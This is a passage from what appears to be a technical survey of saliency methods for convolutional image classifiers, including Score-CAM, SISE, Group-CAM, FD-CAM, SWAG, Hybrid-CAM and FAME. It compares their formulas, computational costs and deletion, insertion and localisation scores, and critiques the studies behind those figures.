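I-GOS and similar methods build each mask gradually, which takes hundreds or thousands of gradient computations. SISE and Group-CAM instead use gradients to discard or merge some of the network's feature maps, then use the resulting maps as masks. Both methods build on Score-CAM, which tests every feature map in a layer.

### Score-CAM, with one forward pass per feature map

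Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) includes a photograph for which these weights were misleading. The researchers took three feature maps, with weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, kept only the part of the image that each map highlighted, and ran the network again. The map with the largest weight, which marked the head, raised the class score the least. One photograph can't show how common this is, but it is a reason to measure a feature map's effect directly.

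Score-CAM does so in three steps:

1. Enlarge the feature map $A^k$ to the size of the image and scale its values to between 0 and 1, which gives a mask $H^k$.
2. Multiply the image $X$ by the mask, run the network, and subtract the logit of a baseline image $X_b$ to get the gain $S_k = f_c(X\odot H^k) - f_c(X_b)$.
3. Repeat for every feature map in the layer, turn the gains into weights that add up to 1, and combine the feature maps:

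$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp S_k}{\sum_j \exp S_j}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

In the example with two dogs, suppose one feature map marks the first dog, another marks the second dog and a third marks a tree. Either dog alone gives the full class score, so the gains are 1, 1 and 0, and the weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Score-CAM therefore highlights both dogs, whereas Grad-CAM gave a blank map. Because an exponential is never zero, the tree also gets some weight, and even a feature map whose mask lowers the score gets a positive weight.

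Because of the exponential, the result also depends on whether the class scores are logits or probabilities. A feature map whose logit gain is 5 higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight. Probabilities differ by at most 1, so using them would limit the ratio between any two weights to about 2.7. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) lists sensitivity to softmax scaling and to the choice of baseline among Score-CAM's weaknesses.

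The main drawback is the amount of computation. ResNet50's last convolutional layer has 2,048 feature maps, so one heatmap takes 2,048 forward passes on masked images, plus one to obtain the feature maps and one for the baseline. That is about a quarter of the 8,000 passes that RISE uses on this network. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) still calls one pass per channel "prohibitive for wide layers".

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs with the VGG16 network, Score-CAM scored 0.077 on deletion and 0.386 on insertion, both better than Grad-CAM's 0.089 and 0.357. Wang and colleagues tested localisation on 500 photographs in which the object filled no more than half the image. On average, 63.7% of a Score-CAM heatmap's total value fell inside the object's bounding box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 36.3% for RISE.

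### SISE in four phases

Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*, wanted finer heatmaps than a network's last layer can give, in less time than RISE takes. Their method, SISE (Semantic Input Sampling for Explanation), has four phases:

1. **Collect.** SISE takes the feature maps at the end of each convolutional block, just before the network moves to a coarser grid. ResNet50 has five such layers with 64, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 feature maps, or 3,904 in all.
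2. **Filter.** A backward pass gives each feature map a total gradient $\alpha_k$, the sum of the class score's gradients over all the map's cells. SISE keeps the map if $\alpha_k > \mu\beta$, where $\beta$ is the largest total in that layer. The default for $\mu$ is 0, so every map with a positive total stays.
3. **Test.** SISE enlarges the remaining maps into masks $m$, runs the classifier on each masked image, and computes a heatmap for each layer:

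$$V(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[f(I\odot m)\,\frac{m(\lambda)}{\sum_{\lambda'} m(\lambda')}\right].$$

4. **Fuse.** SISE combines the layers from shallowest to deepest. At each step it adds the next layer's heatmap, then sets everything to zero outside the region where that deeper heatmap is high.

The test phase uses the RISE formula with a correction for mask size. If a mask that keeps 100 pixels and a mask that keeps 1,000 both give a class score of 0.8, each kept pixel gets 0.008 from the small mask and 0.0008 from the large one. The correction therefore favours evidence concentrated in a few pixels. Under the fusion rule, shallow layers can sharpen the outline of a region but cannot add a region that a deeper layer left out.

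The main test used PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 4,952 test photographs and 20 kinds of object. Sattarzadeh and colleagues measured the "drop", the average percentage by which the class score falls when only the top 15% of pixels remain. A lower drop is better. They did not report deletion or insertion scores, but the drop resembles a single point on an insertion curve. The table gives the ResNet50 results, with times on an Nvidia Tesla T4 graphics card.

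| Method | Drop | Share of heatmap on the object | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISE | 30.9% | 66.1% | 9.21 |
| Score-CAM | 35.4% | 35.6% | 18.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 35.8% | 60.1% | 0.019 |
| Extremal perturbations | 39.4% | 63.2% | 78.37 |
| RISE | 39.8% | 32.9% | 26.08 |

On VGG16, SISE's lead was small, with a drop of 38.4% compared with 39.6% for RISE and 39.8% for Score-CAM. The researchers also used a ResNet-101 network on 1,381 photographs of defects in sheet steel, where the drop was 61.1% for SISE and 63.3% for RISE, so neither method's top pixels preserved much of the score.

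On average, the gradient filter keeps 1,946 of ResNet50's 3,904 feature maps, which saves about half of the forward passes that SISE would otherwise need. SISE needs just 102 fewer passes than Score-CAM, which tests only the last layer. That difference is too small to explain why SISE took half as long as Score-CAM in this test, and on VGG16 both methods took 5.9 seconds. Differences in the code seem more likely to explain SISE's advantage on ResNet50.

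### How strict the filter should be

Raising $\mu$ discards feature maps with small positive gradients. Sattarzadeh and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet50:

| Threshold $\mu$ | Drop | Share of heatmap on the object | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% | 66.1% | 9.21 |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 66.5% | 2.18 |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 65.8% | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 62.5% | 0.38 |

A threshold of 0.3 cuts SISE's running time by three quarters and barely changes its scores. At 0.75, SISE's drop is worse than Grad-CAM's 35.8%, and it still takes 20 times as long as Grad-CAM.

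Sudhakar, Sattarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *ADA-SISE*, let the gradients themselves set the threshold, separately for each image and layer. Ada-SISE uses Otsu's method, an automatic way to divide a list of numbers into a low group and a high group. It picks the cut that maximises

$$w_L\,w_H\,(\bar v_H-\bar v_L)^2,$$

where $w_L$ and $w_H$ are the shares of the values in each group and $\bar v_L$ and $\bar v_H$ are the group averages. Suppose five feature maps have positive gradient totals of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0. Cutting between 0.2 and 0.9 gives 0.16, and the next best cut gives 0.09, so only the last two maps go on to the test phase. The formula printed in the Ada-SISE paper swaps the shares and the averages, and in this example it would keep only the map with 1.0. This may be a slip in the text that does not affect the software.

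Ada-SISE kept an average of 1,290 feature maps on ResNet50, a third fewer than SISE, and the time fell from 9.21 to 6.29 seconds while the drop stayed at 30.9%. On VGG16, the time fell from 5.96 to 4.23 seconds and the drop rose from 38.4% to 38.9%. A fixed threshold of 0.3 was almost three times as fast as Ada-SISE on ResNet50, and its drop was only 0.6 points higher. Sudhakar and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold would be brittle on new data. That is plausible, but they did not test it, so the demonstrated benefit of Ada-SISE is that users don't have to choose a threshold.

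### Fixed masks and stability

Sattarzadeh and colleagues say that RISE is unstable because it uses random masks, and that extremal perturbations are unstable because the search starts from a random mask. SISE has no random step, so it gives the same heatmap every time it runs on the same image. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) provides evidence of the instability in RISE, which did not reliably converge for most of the images examined and could highlight different parts of the same image under different mask settings. The paper also found that RISE heatmaps changed noticeably with the baseline image, which fills the hidden area. SISE also has to fill that area, so it has the same problem.

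SISE could be less stable than RISE when the image changes. With a fixed seed, RISE can test two similar images with exactly the same masks, whereas SISE takes its masks from the image, so they change with it. SISE also has hard cut-offs. A feature map contributes a full mask if its gradient total is just above zero, and nothing if it is just below. A single map among 1,946 has little effect, but the cut-off in the fusion phase can remove a whole region at once.

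Neither SISE paper reports max-sensitivity, so the closest evidence concerns Score-CAM. *Poly-CAM* (2022) made ten random changes to each image, each of up to 0.02 per pixel value. On ResNet50, max-sensitivity was 0.019 for Score-CAM, 0.021 for Grad-CAM and 0.784 for RISE. This suggests that masks made from feature maps can give very stable heatmaps, at least without SISE's cut-offs.

However, *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) found that RISE and Grad-CAM were the most stable methods on ResNet50, with a radius of 0.2. Sampling noise could explain part of the conflict with *Poly-CAM* if the *Poly-CAM* test drew new RISE masks for every changed image. It cannot explain all of it, because their results also conflict for sliding occlusion, which has no random step. On VGG16, occlusion was among the most stable methods in the 2020 study and had a max-sensitivity of 2.5 in *Poly-CAM*.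 The two studies may have scaled the heatmaps differently. The claim that SISE is more stable than RISE holds only for repeated runs on the same image until someone tests both under one protocol with fixed RISE masks.

### What a gradient filter can lose

Score-CAM finds both dogs in the two-dog example because it tests every feature map. SISE misses them because it keeps only feature maps whose gradients total more than zero. Both dogs' maps have a gradient of zero, so SISE discards them before testing any masked images. This filter brings back the saturation problem that testing masked images was supposed to solve. If the tree's feature map had a slightly positive gradient, SISE would test only the tree's map.

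When a class score is close to its maximum, the gradients in a real network are small but rarely exactly zero, and minor local effects can decide their sign. Summing gradients over the whole grid causes another kind of error. Suppose a feature map has four cells with activations 2, 0, 0 and 0, and gradients 3, −2, −2 and −2. The gradients sum to −3, so SISE discards the map, even though the only active cell has a positive gradient. Multiplying each gradient by its activation before summing, as SIGCAM does, gives 6.

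How much such errors matter depends on how much the feature maps duplicate one another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this in *gScoreCAM* on CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption matches an image. Their method applies Score-CAM to only the 300 feature maps, out of 3,072, with the highest average gradients, which makes it about eight times faster than Score-CAM. They also tried 300 feature maps chosen at random. On ImageNet-v2, a newer set of ImageNet-style photographs, localisation accuracy was 56.6% with the maps chosen by gradient and 55.1% with the random ones. On COCO, whose photographs contain many objects, the figures were 20.8% and 18.6%.

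Random selection did almost as well, so wrongly discarding a few feature maps should rarely do much harm. It also means that gradients are only a slightly better guide than chance, at least for localisation in this network. The dangerous errors are systematic ones, in which the filter discards every map that marks the same piece of evidence. Saturation can cause this because it flattens the gradients of all those maps together. Average scores over thousands of photographs would hide such failures. A user worried about a particular image could test a random sample of the discarded maps to see whether any raises the class score as much as the maps SISE kept.

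### Group-CAM merges feature maps before testing them

Where SISE discards feature maps, Group-CAM adds them together. Zhang, Rao and Yang (2021), in *Group-CAM*, who also developed SIGCAM, describe an algorithm that needs only a few dozen passes:

1. Compute the Grad-CAM weight $w_k$ of each feature map in the last convolutional layer, which takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.
2. Split the feature maps into 32 groups of neighbouring channels. With 2,048 channels, each group has 64.
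3. Add up the weighted maps in each group $\ell$ and replace negative values with zero: $M_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_{k\in\ell} w_k A^k\big)$.
4. Remove noise by setting every value below the group's 70th percentile to zero. Scale the rest to between 0 and 1 and enlarge the result into a mask $M'_\ell$.
5. Keep the image where the mask is high, use a blurred copy $\tilde I$ elsewhere, and measure the gain over the fully blurred image: $\alpha_\ell = f(I\odot M'_\ell + \tilde I\odot(1-M'_\ell)) - f(\tilde I)$.
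6. Add up the masks, each multiplied by its gain, and replace negative values with zero.

This takes 34 forward passes (one for the original image, one for the blurred copy and 32 for the masks), while Score-CAM needs about 2,050 on ResNet50. Merging can also lose evidence. Channel order in a trained network has no particular meaning, so each group is an arbitrary mixture. If two maps in a group contribute 3 and −3 at the same cell, they cancel and the mask hides that cell. In the two-dog example, all the weights for the dogs are zero, so their evidence never gets into a mask.

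With one group and no noise removal, Group-CAM reduces to Grad-CAM. The experiments with different numbers of groups therefore show what testing masked images adds. Zhang and colleagues used the first 5,000 ImageNet validation images:

| Groups | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.112 | 0.617 |
| 4 | 0.112 | 0.643 |
| 32 | 0.113 | 0.655 |
| 256 | 0.113 | 0.658 |

With four masks, Group-CAM achieves about two thirds of the improvement in insertion score that it achieves with 32, and going from 32 to 256 adds almost nothing. The deletion score does not improve at all. Testing more masks therefore helped Group-CAM rank regions that are sufficient for the prediction, but did not help it find the necessary ones.

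In a localisation test on 5,000 COCO images, the highest point of the Group-CAM heatmap fell inside the object's box in 57.5% of cases, averaged over the object classes. Grad-CAM scored 56.7%, RISE 54.3% and Score-CAM 51.0%. Group-CAM took 0.09 seconds per image on an Nvidia 2080 Ti, compared with 0.03 for Grad-CAM, 2.46 for Score-CAM and 38.23 for RISE.

Group-CAM is fast enough to compute heatmaps while training a network. Zhang and colleagues used a simplified, gradient-free version to find the unimportant parts of each training image, blurred those parts, and trained ResNet50 on the blurred images for 20 more rounds. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.15% to 76.74%. Some of the gain might come from the additional training alone, because the comparison is with the network before those rounds.

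### FD-CAM combines switching with gradients

Testing feature maps one at a time has a weakness of its own. If several channels respond to the same ear, switching one of them off changes little, because the others still carry the information. FD-CAM, by Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FD-CAM*, therefore switches similar channels together. For each channel, it finds the 5% of channels whose feature maps are most similar, using the cosine similarity between the grids. It then runs the network twice, once with this group switched off and once with only this group switched on:

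$$s_k = \tfrac12\Big[\big(f(X)-f_{\text{off}}(X)\big) + f_{\text{on}}(X)\Big].$$

The off run tests whether the prediction needs the group, and the on run tests whether the group is enough, much like deletion and insertion. Suppose each dog in the two-dog example has its own group of channels. The dogs are in different places, so their feature maps are not similar and FD-CAM does not group their channels together. Switching off either group changes nothing, but each group alone gives a score of 1, so $s_k$ is ½ for both, whereas it would be 0 without the on run.

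FD-CAM then scales $s_k$ and the Grad-CAM weight to between 0 and 1 across the layer, written $\hat s_k$ and $\hat\alpha_k$, and combines them:

$$\omega_k = \hat\alpha_k\,e^{\hat s_k} - 0.5.$$

In this formula, the gradient can outweigh the test result. A channel with the lowest gradient in the layer has $\hat\alpha_k=0$ and gets a weight of −0.5, however much its group affects the prediction. The exponential is at most 2.72, so every channel with $\hat\alpha_k$ below 0.18 gets a negative weight. FD-CAM discards no feature map before testing it, but it can still suppress one because of a misleading gradient.

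FD-CAM needs two runs per channel, or 1,024 for VGG16's last convolutional layer, twice as many as Score-CAM. Each run can be short because FD-CAM switches channels on or off inside the network, so only the later layers have to run again. Li and colleagues do not report running times.

They compared methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG16. The table shows their scores beside those Zhang and colleagues obtained on all 50,000 validation images with VGG19. Each cell gives the deletion score, then the insertion score.

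| Method | Zhang and colleagues, VGG19 | Li and colleagues, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.133 / 0.535 | 0.112 / 0.536 |
| RISE | 0.117 / 0.540 | not tested |
| Score-CAM | 0.115 / 0.551 | 0.106 / 0.542 |
| Group-CAM | 0.123 / 0.568 | 0.092 / 0.540 |
| Ablation-CAM | not tested | 0.101 / 0.550 |
| FD-CAM | not tested | 0.100 / 0.553 |

Ablation-CAM, which uses no gradients, switches off one channel at a time. The two columns disagree about Score-CAM and Group-CAM. In the first, Score-CAM has the better deletion score and Group-CAM the better insertion score, and in the second the reverse is true. (The Group-CAM paper says that Group-CAM beats every method except XRAI on deletion, but its own table shows Score-CAM and RISE ahead of it and XRAI last.) Neither is clearly more faithful, so Group-CAM's advantage is that it gets similar scores with about a sixtieth of Score-CAM's passes on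 ResNet50.

FD-CAM's lead is small too. Subtracting deletion from insertion gives 0.453 for FD-CAM and 0.449 for Ablation-CAM. Removing the constant 0.5 from the weight formula, a value Li and colleagues chose empirically, lowers FD-CAM's score to 0.439, below Ablation-CAM's. An early version that combined gradients with switching off single channels scored 0.418, worse than either Grad-CAM (0.424) or Ablation-CAM. Grouping the channels raised this to 0.438, and adding a run that switches them on gave the final score. The improvement came from better perturbations rather than from merely combining perturbation with gradients.

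Gradients seem to contribute more to localisation. On photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, the highest point of the heatmap fell inside the right object's box for 83.7% of objects with FD-CAM, 81.2% with Grad-CAM, 78.5% with Score-CAM and 58.2% with Ablation-CAM. Li and colleagues suggest that when a minor object has a very low class score, perturbations barely change that score, but its gradient can still be informative.

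### Passes saved and seconds saved

For a network with ResNet50's feature maps, the methods need the following numbers of test runs, not counting the initial forward pass, any backward pass or a run on the baseline image:

| Method | Test runs | Compared with RISE |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 8,000 | – |
| FD-CAM | 4,096 (partial) | 49% fewer |
| Score-CAM | 2,048 | 74% fewer |
| SISE | about 1,946 | 76% fewer |
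| Ada-SISE | about 1,290 | 84% fewer |
| Group-CAM | 32 | 99.6% fewer |

SISE saves most of its computation by using feature maps instead of random masks, and Score-CAM does the same without gradients. Gradients make a large difference only in Group-CAM. Eshghi and colleagues describe another way to reduce the number of masks, Cluster-CAM, which clusters similar feature maps and so needs fewer forward passes.

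The saving in seconds is much harder to determine. Score-CAM took about 8 times as long as gradient-based methods in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, 82 times as long as Grad-CAM in the Group-CAM paper and 956 times as long in the SISE paper. A claim that a hybrid is "ten times faster than Score-CAM" therefore means little without details of the Score-CAM implementation used in the comparison.

### SWAG, which skips the test

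Gradients can also be used to score regions directly, without running the model on masked images. *SWAG*, by Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, divides the image into about 300 superpixels and scores each by the average gradient of its pixels, ignoring sign. This takes one forward and one backward pass, and 0.18 seconds on ResNet50, compared with 0.03 for Grad-CAM and 17.48 for RISE on the same machine. In two variants, the superpixel boundaries follow the gradient map, either alone or together with the image's colours.

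On ImageNet with ResNet50, SWAG's deletion score (lower is better) was 0.119 with ordinary superpixels and 0.095 with superpixels drawn from gradients, compared with 0.124 for RISE, 0.125 for LIME and 0.142 for Grad-CAM. SWAG also did better than Grad-CAM and LIME on ROAR, the test that retrains the network, on datasets of bird and dog photographs.

SWAG's results depend on its use of guided backpropagation, a modified backward pass that blocks negative signals at each ReLU. With plain gradients, the deletion score on ResNet50 worsened from 0.119 to 0.190, well behind Grad-CAM. Wang and colleagues left guided backpropagation out of their localisation test because they considered it more like an edge detector than a heatmap. Hartley and colleagues tested whether edges could explain SWAG's results by weighting the patches with an edge detector. This scored 0.188, about the same as plain gradients,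 so edges alone do not explain the results.

Part of the advantage probably comes from using small regions, since sharp heatmaps tend to score better on the deletion test. Guided backpropagation without patches scored 0.074, better than every version of SWAG. Giving LIME superpixels drawn from gradients improved its score from 0.126 to 0.099, close to that of the best version of SWAG.

SWAG did poorly on localisation with ResNet50. Its heatmaps led to the wrong box for at least 50.7% of images with each of three ways of turning a heatmap into a box. A fixed map that marks the centre of every image was wrong for about 48%, and Grad-CAM for 44% to 46%. SWAG also has no protection against saturation. It would give both dogs a score of zero in the two-dog example, and it could not detect the mistake because it doesn't test masked images.

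### Hybrid-CAM on mammograms

Ghorbel, Siyavashi and Herglotz (2026), in *Explainability in ConvNeXt V2 for Contrast-Enhanced Spectral Mammography*, test a hybrid that needs only ten masked images. Hybrid-CAM starts from a Grad-CAM map $A$ and keeps its top 1% of pixels, then the top 2%, and so on up to 90%, each time with a blurred copy of the image elsewhere. It measures how much each mask $M_p$ raises the logit above that of the fully blurred image, counts a fall as zero, and calls the result $\Delta(p)$. The heatmap is the Grad-CAM map multiplied by

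$$S = \sum_p \frac{\Delta(p)}{\sqrt p}\,M_p.$$

Because the masks are nested, every mask that keeps a pixel also keeps all pixels with higher Grad-CAM values, so $S$ is at least as high at those pixels. Multiplying by $S$ can increase the contrast between two pixels or produce a tie at zero, but it cannot reverse their order. Hybrid-CAM therefore cannot correct a Grad-CAM map that ranks the wrong region first. Deletion and insertion depend only on the order, so a pixel-by-pixel test would give Hybrid-CAM and Grad-CAM the same scores, apart from ties. Ghorbel and colleagues ranked square patches by their average value, which can change the order a little.

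The classifier was a ConvNeXt V2 network that labels mammograms as benign or malignant. The scores cover the 32 malignant and 83 benign test images that it classified correctly. For the malignant ones, with deletion first and insertion second, they were:

| Method | Intermediate layer | Deepest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-CAM | 0.350 / 0.963 | 0.735 / 0.612 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.361 / 0.958 | 0.737 / 0.593 |
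| Score-CAM | 0.955 / 0.407 | 0.254 / 0.911 |

At the intermediate layer, Hybrid-CAM beats Grad-CAM by 0.011 on deletion and 0.005 on insertion. With 32 images and no measure of uncertainty, these differences could easily be due to chance. The choice of layer matters far more. Score-CAM is by far the worst method at the intermediate layer but by far the best at the deepest, where it also has the lowest deletion score in the table. On benign images at the deepest layer, Hybrid-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM on both deletion (0.928 against 0.888) and insertion (0.827 against 0.906).

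The reported figures are also inconsistent. Ghorbel and colleagues give a test set of 141 images, but their counts of correct predictions, sensitivity (56.1%), specificity (92.2%) and precision (82.1%) together imply 147. At those rates, the network missed 25 of 57 cancers. The evaluation excludes these missed cancers, although they are the cases where a radiologist would most want to know what the network relied on.

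## FAME, which uses gradients to alter the image

SISE, Group-CAM and Hybrid-CAM take their masks from feature maps, so they can't test evidence that those maps leave out. FAME (Feature Activation Map Explanation), which Zhang and Günther published in May 2026, changes the pixels directly, a little at a time, instead of using masks.

### How FAME works

1. Make a copy $\bar x$ of the image $x$.
2. Run the network forward and backward on the copy to get the gradient of the class's logit $z_c$ for every pixel value.
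3. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute value and move the copy a small step against it:

$$\bar x \leftarrow \bar x - \eta\,\frac{\nabla_{\bar x}\, z_c}{\max|\nabla_{\bar x}\, z_c|}.$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 500 iterations, with $\eta = 1/255$.
5. Take the absolute difference $|\bar x - x|$, convert it to greyscale, blur it with a Gaussian filter (standard deviation 7.7) and divide by the maximum, so that the highest score is 1.

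If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 1/255 is one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. The most sensitive value moves by one level per iteration and the others by less. Over 500 iterations, a pixel could go from white to black.

Occlusion and RISE fix the shape of a patch and its fill in advance, whereas FAME changes each pixel separately and can make it brighter or darker. FAME also computes a new gradient after every step, while a plain gradient describes only the original image. For a linear classifier, the gradient never changes, so FAME would give the same map as a blurred plain gradient unless some pixels reached the end of their range. On a real network, any advantage over a single gradient therefore has to come from how the gradient changes between steps.

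Dividing by the largest value helps with saturation unless the gradient is exactly zero, as in the two-dog example, where FAME cannot start. If the flat part of the function instead sloped very slightly, and equally for both dogs, the division would turn that slope into full-size steps. Each dog would fade by 1/255 per step, and after 128 steps the class score would start to fall steeply.

The same division can also mislead. Let $t$ be the visibility of a tree that barely matters, and let

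$$f = \min(1,\,x_1+x_2) + 0.001\,(x_1+x_2) + 0.002\,t.$$

On the flat part, the tree's slope is twice that of each dog, so the tree fades twice as fast. The tree is gone after 255 steps, when the dogs are half faded, and the dogs disappear within another 128. If no value can go below 0, all three have moved by 1 and FAME scores them equally. Yet hiding both dogs lowers $f$ by 1.002, and hiding the tree lowers it by only 0.002. FAME measures how far a pixel moved, not how much the score fell as a result. Multiplying each step by the gradient at that point, as integrated gradients does, would correctly give the tree 0.002.

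### Feature-map cells that respond to distant pixels

Zhang and Günther also used FAME to test the assumption behind enlarged Grad-CAM maps. A ResNet's last feature maps are 7 × 7 grids, so enlarging a Grad-CAM map made from them to 224 × 224 pixels assigns each cell's score to the 32 × 32 square beneath it. To find out which pixels a cell responds to, they replaced the logit with the cell's total activation across all channels and used FAME to push this total towards zero.

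On a photograph of a bear, some cells of ResNet101 depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on large parts of the body and background. In a shallow face-recognition network, cells mostly matched the pixels beneath them. In two deeper face-recognition networks, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face. These results are visual examples from a few images and don't measure how much of the influence on a cell came from outside the square beneath it.

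Other work supports the basic finding. A cell's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) gives an average receptive field of about 70% for VGG19, the lowest of the networks it evaluated. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, 2023) studied networks that recognise birds by comparing parts of a photograph with learned examples. They changed only pixels outside the box that supposedly contained the matching part, and in one example the match score fell by 75%. But their changes were adversarial, like those in FAME, so the two experiments share a weakness.

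The clearest evidence, which requires no search, comes from a VGG-style network that Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained for *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. Its final layers ignore the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature map. Those 9 rows correspond to the bottom 144 rows of pixels, but only the bottom 54 rows of pixels have no effect on the output. The other 90 affect it through cells higher up in the feature map, so a cell in this network can depend on pixels up to 90 rows below the part of the image it corresponds to.

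A pixel can lie within a cell's receptive field and still have little effect on the cell. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that influence is concentrated near the centre of the receptive field and falls off roughly like a Gaussian. For $n$ layers of 3 × 3 filters with equal weights, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2n/3}$ pixels. With 20 layers that is 3.7 pixels, although the receptive field is 41 pixels wide. Influence is less concentrated in real networks, because moving to coarser grids and training both widen the effective area. Luo and colleagues measured influence by the gradient, so their result concerns tiny changes, while FAME makes large changes aimed at one cell.

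An enlarged Grad-CAM map therefore shows where in the grid the evidence ended up, which may not be where in the image it came from. The difference matters little for a large object in the middle of a photograph, but a lot when checking whether the classifier used the animal or the snow beside it. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes enlarging each cell with a Gaussian that covers its receptive field. This spreads the score more realistically, but a Gaussian centred on the cell would still miss the shift towards the middle of the face.

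Taimeskhanov and colleagues built their network to demonstrate a separate fault. Grad-CAM and most of its relatives give each feature map a single weight, so they can highlight areas that the later layers ignore. HiResCAM is an exception because it weights every cell separately. This fault does not arise in ResNet50, because it averages each feature map before one last linear layer, which makes the gradient the same in every cell. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore got almost identical scores in the FAME paper's ImageNet test. Both still enlarge a coarse grid, so distant pixels remain a problem.

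### The ImageNet test

Zhang and Günther compared FAME with Grad-CAM and three related methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five per class, that every network in the study classified correctly. They used ROAD to remove the top-ranked pixels and measured how much the network's performance fell, so a higher score is better here. Some scores are above 1, so they can't be drops in accuracy or probability and are probably drops in the logit. The overlap columns give the intersection over union with the labelled object at three thresholds. Zhang and Günther's conference poster identifies the network as ResNet50.

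| Method | ROAD, 10% removed | ROAD, 30% | ROAD, 50% | Overlap, threshold 0.3 | Overlap, 0.5 | Overlap, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAME | 0.425 | 1.150 | 2.167 | 46.1% | 29.1% | 10.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 1.035 | 2.256 | 38.8% | 23.4% | 10.2% |
| FullGradCAM | 0.253 | 1.020 | 2.289 | 48.8% | 33.1% | 13.1% |

FullGradCAM combines gradients from the input and all the intermediate layers. It had the best overlap with the object at every threshold, though a classifier doesn't have to use the whole object.

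Removing the top 10% of pixels ranked by FAME did about 60% more damage than removing Grad-CAM's top 10%. FAME's lead shrank to 11% when 30% of pixels were removed, and at 50% it was behind both of the other methods in the table. FAME therefore seems good at finding the most important pixels but unremarkable at ranking the rest. One likely reason is that FAME's finer map can pick out small important spots, while Grad-CAM has to mark a large area around each one.

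The evaluation compares FAME only with methods from the Grad-CAM family, not with RISE or I-GOS, which limits what one can conclude. It also omits a plain gradient with the same blur, which is what FAME produces if it stops after one step. Without that score, one cannot tell how much of FAME's lead comes from the other 499 steps and how much from working with pixels instead of a 7 × 7 grid.

Zhang and Günther also left out the insertion version of ROAD for ImageNet. They explain that recognising an object requires larger connected regions, whereas pixel-level methods mark smaller, disconnected ones. That is a reason to expect FAME to do badly, but a bad result would have been informative, because in the I-GOS experiments the insertion score revealed masks that had lowered the class score without covering the object.

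### Face recognition and CorrRISE

A second test, on face verification, did compare FAME with a perturbation method. A network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and classifies two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are similar enough. FAME alters one photograph to reduce this similarity and keeps the other photograph's embedding fixed.

Its rival was CorrRISE, from Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*. CorrRISE generates 500 random masks, each with ten patches of 30 × 30 pixels on a 112 × 112 photograph, and records the similarity $s_i$ under each mask $M_i$. The score of pixel $\lambda$ is a correlation across the masks:

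$$S(\lambda) = \mathrm{corr}_i\big(M_i(\lambda),\ s_i\big).$$

A positive value means that the two faces tend to match better when the pixel is visible. Like RISE, the method needs no access to the network's gradients, but the correlation avoids RISE's problem of giving positive scores to irrelevant regions. In the two-dog example, RISE gave each dog 1 and the irrelevant tree ¾, while the correlation with the same four masks is 0.58 for each dog and 0 for the tree. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs, Lu and colleagues report a deletion score of 23.3 and an insertion score of 85.7 for CorrRISE, compared with 34.4 and 81.8 for an adapted RISE. These scores measure verification accuracy, in percent, as pixels disappear or return.

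Zhang and Günther compared FAME with CorrRISE on three networks under eight sets of conditions, including sunglasses, scarves, surveillance cameras at three distances, and frontal faces paired with profiles. On insertion, FAME scored better in 21 of the 24 comparisons, worse in two and the same in one. On deletion, it scored better in 16, worse in five and the same in three. CorrRISE had the better deletion score at the longest camera distance on all three networks.

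Most of the gaps between FAME and CorrRISE are small. On the largest network, with frontal and profile photographs, FAME scored 55.8 for deletion and 96.2 for insertion, against 56.3 and 96.1 for CorrRISE. The largest gap was for pairs of frontal faces on the same network, where FAME scored 65.7 for deletion and CorrRISE 86.5. With neutral, uncovered faces, every method scored between 50 and 55 on both tests, so that condition hardly distinguishes them. Zhang and Günther describe their CorrRISE patches as black, whereas the original draws a random value for each patch, which may have slightly affected the results. FAME is at least as good as CorrRISE here and probably slightly better.

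CorrRISE may not be a strong baseline, however. In *Faces in Focus*, Borsukiewicz, Diallo and colleagues averaged each person's heatmaps over several photographs, then blacked out the top 1% of pixels in all of those photographs. Blacking out the pixels CorrRISE ranked highest left recognition accuracy at 95.4%, averaged over seven networks, compared with about 97% for intact photographs. Blacking out those Grad-CAM++ ranked highest reduced it to 62.2%. The comparison favoured Grad-CAM++, because they tuned its layer and loss function but ran CorrRISE with its published settings. The test also rewards finding regions that matter across many photographs, while CorrRISE explains one pair at a time. Still, Grad-CAM++ would have been a useful addition to the FAME comparison.

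### Whether adversarial changes explain a decision

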